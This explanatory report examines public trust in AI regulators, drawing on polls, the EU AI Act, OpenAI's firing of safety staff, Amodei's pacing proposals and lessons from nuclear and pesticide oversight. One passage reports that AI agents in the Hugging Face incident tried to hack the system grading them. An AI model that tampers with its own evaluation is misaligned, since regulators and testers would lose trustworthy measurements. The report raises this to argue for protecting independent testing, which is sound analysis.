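The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives officials more power on paper. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Officials still start with the company's own tests, but if its documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026.

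In 2023 the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, whose own specialists test AI models. It had no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, so its access depended on agreements with companies. A body like this can take its own measurements, unlike a state office that only receives documents, but a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

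### Polls on regulators and testing

Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* compares 25 countries in 2025. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey that ran from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) give more recent American figures. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

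| Source and date of poll | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, spring 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively | Median 55% trust it, 32% do not |
| Vigers and Lall, spring 2025 | US adults | Who should test AI for safety before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Little or none 67% |
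| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | The same people | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Little or none 59% |
| The Hill, May 2026 | Republican voters | How to handle testing before release | Mandatory 71%, voluntary 17%, none 12% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Whether they trust the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety | Government 30%, Anthropic 14% |

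Trust in AI regulation ranges from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. It is also related to people's other opinions. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the European Union trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). In Greece, people who were mainly excited about AI were twice as likely to trust the EU to regulate it as people who were mainly concerned.

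Americans' confidence in the government to regulate AI seems to depend on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares 2024, under President Biden, with 2026, under President Trump. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The overall share rose by only five points, which hides the larger shifts within each party. A new AI regulator could lose one party's trust after an election without doing anything wrong.

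Most Americans want more regulation of AI despite their low confidence in the government. In October 2026, 66% wanted more and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate it. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports another poll from that autumn, in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. These results are compatible, because people may want an agency that employs independent experts.

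Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Verasight asked its question during a public dispute between Anthropic and the government over a new model. Its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, found that people trusted the government twice as much, but 56% of respondents said they did not know enough to have an opinion. In the same survey, 89% wanted companies to publish their safety tests and 89% wanted independent reviews. The survey mentioned no drawbacks to either proposal, so the answers can't show which one people would choose if they had to pick. The Gallup question is more informative because it compared possible testers, though respondents could select more than one.

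The trust questions in these polls were all about "the government", a whole country or the EU, so the polls could not detect a gap between trust in an AI regulator and trust in the government, like the one in the French nuclear survey. They also did not test whether people would believe an official who called a model safe based on its developer's tests.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Regulators and outside evaluators also depend on company employees being willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

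OpenAI says that an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini's magazine, *Fortune*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not disclosed the details.

The three researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. All three deny leaking concerns about one of the company's models to a news site.

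Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or the researchers it fired are right. A company whose technology hackers want to steal needs confidentiality rules, and an employee with sincere worries about safety can break them. The researchers also fear that their dismissal will make colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI may use it to justify giving outside auditors less access. Either would leave evaluators knowing less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings. Nobody has yet measured whether either has happened.

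A whistleblower exposed the Hamaoka fraud after the regulator had missed it, so legal protection for employees is important. The Illinois law protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It might not protect an ordinary technical conversation with an invited evaluator. California lets safety staff sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, while in Illinois and New York only the attorney general can enforce the law.

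### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The public is suspicious of rules that AI companies propose for themselves. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought such proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. The argument over Amodei's plan for federal legislation centers on the same suspicion.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and slower development overall. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. The earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), asked for evaluators with access like an employee's to check that a company kept its safety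 commitments and to report incidents. Amodei's precedent was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would be writing rules that only they could afford. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. Sacks says such costs make no sense for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

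A law can meet part of this objection by exempting small companies, as Illinois does with its revenue threshold. Exemptions carry a risk, though. Safety advocates have long warned that people can download smaller models and customise them in ways that leave few safeguards. Anthropic would also have an advantage under Amodei's law, since it already works with embedded evaluators and has taken other steps towards his proposals. But in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either.

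A different danger is capture of the kind seen at Japan's nuclear agency, where officials knew much less than the companies they regulated. Evaluators embedded in an AI company would reduce that gap in knowledge, but they would work with its staff every day and might come to see risks the same way. Their independence would depend on who hired and paid them, and on whether they could publish without the company's consent. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can also end it.

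### Where the comparison with older industries breaks down

AI developers hold the data, control access and know best what the results mean, just as Metropolitan Edison, BP and TEPCO did. Other parts of the comparison are weaker.

Few AI regulators have a record for people to judge. New York is creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee AI developers, and Illinois has given that job to an emergency agency. Most Japanese adults who had not heard of their nuclear regulator neither trusted nor distrusted it, and people may feel the same about AI regulators. If so, an accident would have no trust to destroy, and what officials say during the first serious incident may shape public opinion more than it would for an established regulator, though no study has tested this.

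AI also changes faster than reactors or pesticides. European officials could spend years reviewing glyphosate because the chemical stayed the same. Even under Amodei's 90-day wait, a company could use a new model to start building its successor up to four times between annual audits. When the auditor's report came out, the company might already have replaced the model it described.

Harm from AI is also harder to measure. The Gulf estimates were wrong by a factor of about ten, but everyone agreed on what a barrel was, so later measurements could settle the argument. AI has no agreed unit of danger. A test can show that a model completed a task, but people still disagree about how much that task would help someone make a weapon. An official who wrongly called a model safe might therefore never be clearly proved wrong, and the public might never learn whether to trust that official.

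The model can also interfere with its own test. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack into the system that graded them. The instruments at Three Mile Island also misled people, but a reactor cannot try to influence its readings. Independent testers will need to protect their measurements from the model as well as from the company.

People who live near a reactor have almost no direct experience of how it works, but millions use AI every day. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots and 24% did so daily. Those users can judge for themselves whether a chatbot gives bad travel advice, but not whether it could help someone attack a power grid. Familiarity hasn't made people much fonder of AI, either. Adults under 30 use it more than older adults do, yet 48% of them expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, compared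 with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

### Which lessons have evidence behind them

The advice to be open about mistakes and uncertainty is based on experiments. These studied nuclear managers and health officials, not AI, but their results agreed. An AI regulator could apply the findings by publishing the range of a model's test results instead of one reassuring score. Research on disclosure suggests that any gain in trust would be small.

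The case for checking company data independently rests on accidents and scandals, such as the Gulf spill and the German glyphosate review. Both examples concern finding errors rather than winning public trust. They apply fairly directly to AI because in each case the company had produced or selected the evidence. An AI auditor should therefore be able to see every test a company ran, including any it left out of its report, and to run new ones.

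It is unknown whether audits would make people trust an AI regulator more. The polls show that people want independent testers, but they may not believe the testers' results. The treated water at Fukushima had outside checks, but most Japanese people had never heard of them.

The advice to separate promotion from oversight rests mostly on analogy. Inquiries into mad cow disease and Fukushima give good reasons to worry about a body that does both, but no experiment has isolated the effect of combining them. Governments face the same conflict with AI. In the Gallup survey, 79% of Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others, and 80% wanted safety rules even if they slowed development. The federal testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business. After an accident, this would give people a reason to suspect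 that the centre's staff had gone easy on the developer, though it doesn't show that they would.

There is also little experimental evidence that naming the source of a claim preserves trust. An official who oversees AI developers could name the company, as Scranton did at Three Mile Island, by saying that the developer reports no dangerous results and that nobody outside the company has repeated its tests. This might not save much trust if the developer turned out to be wrong, but it takes almost no effort, and the public would learn how much checking has been done.
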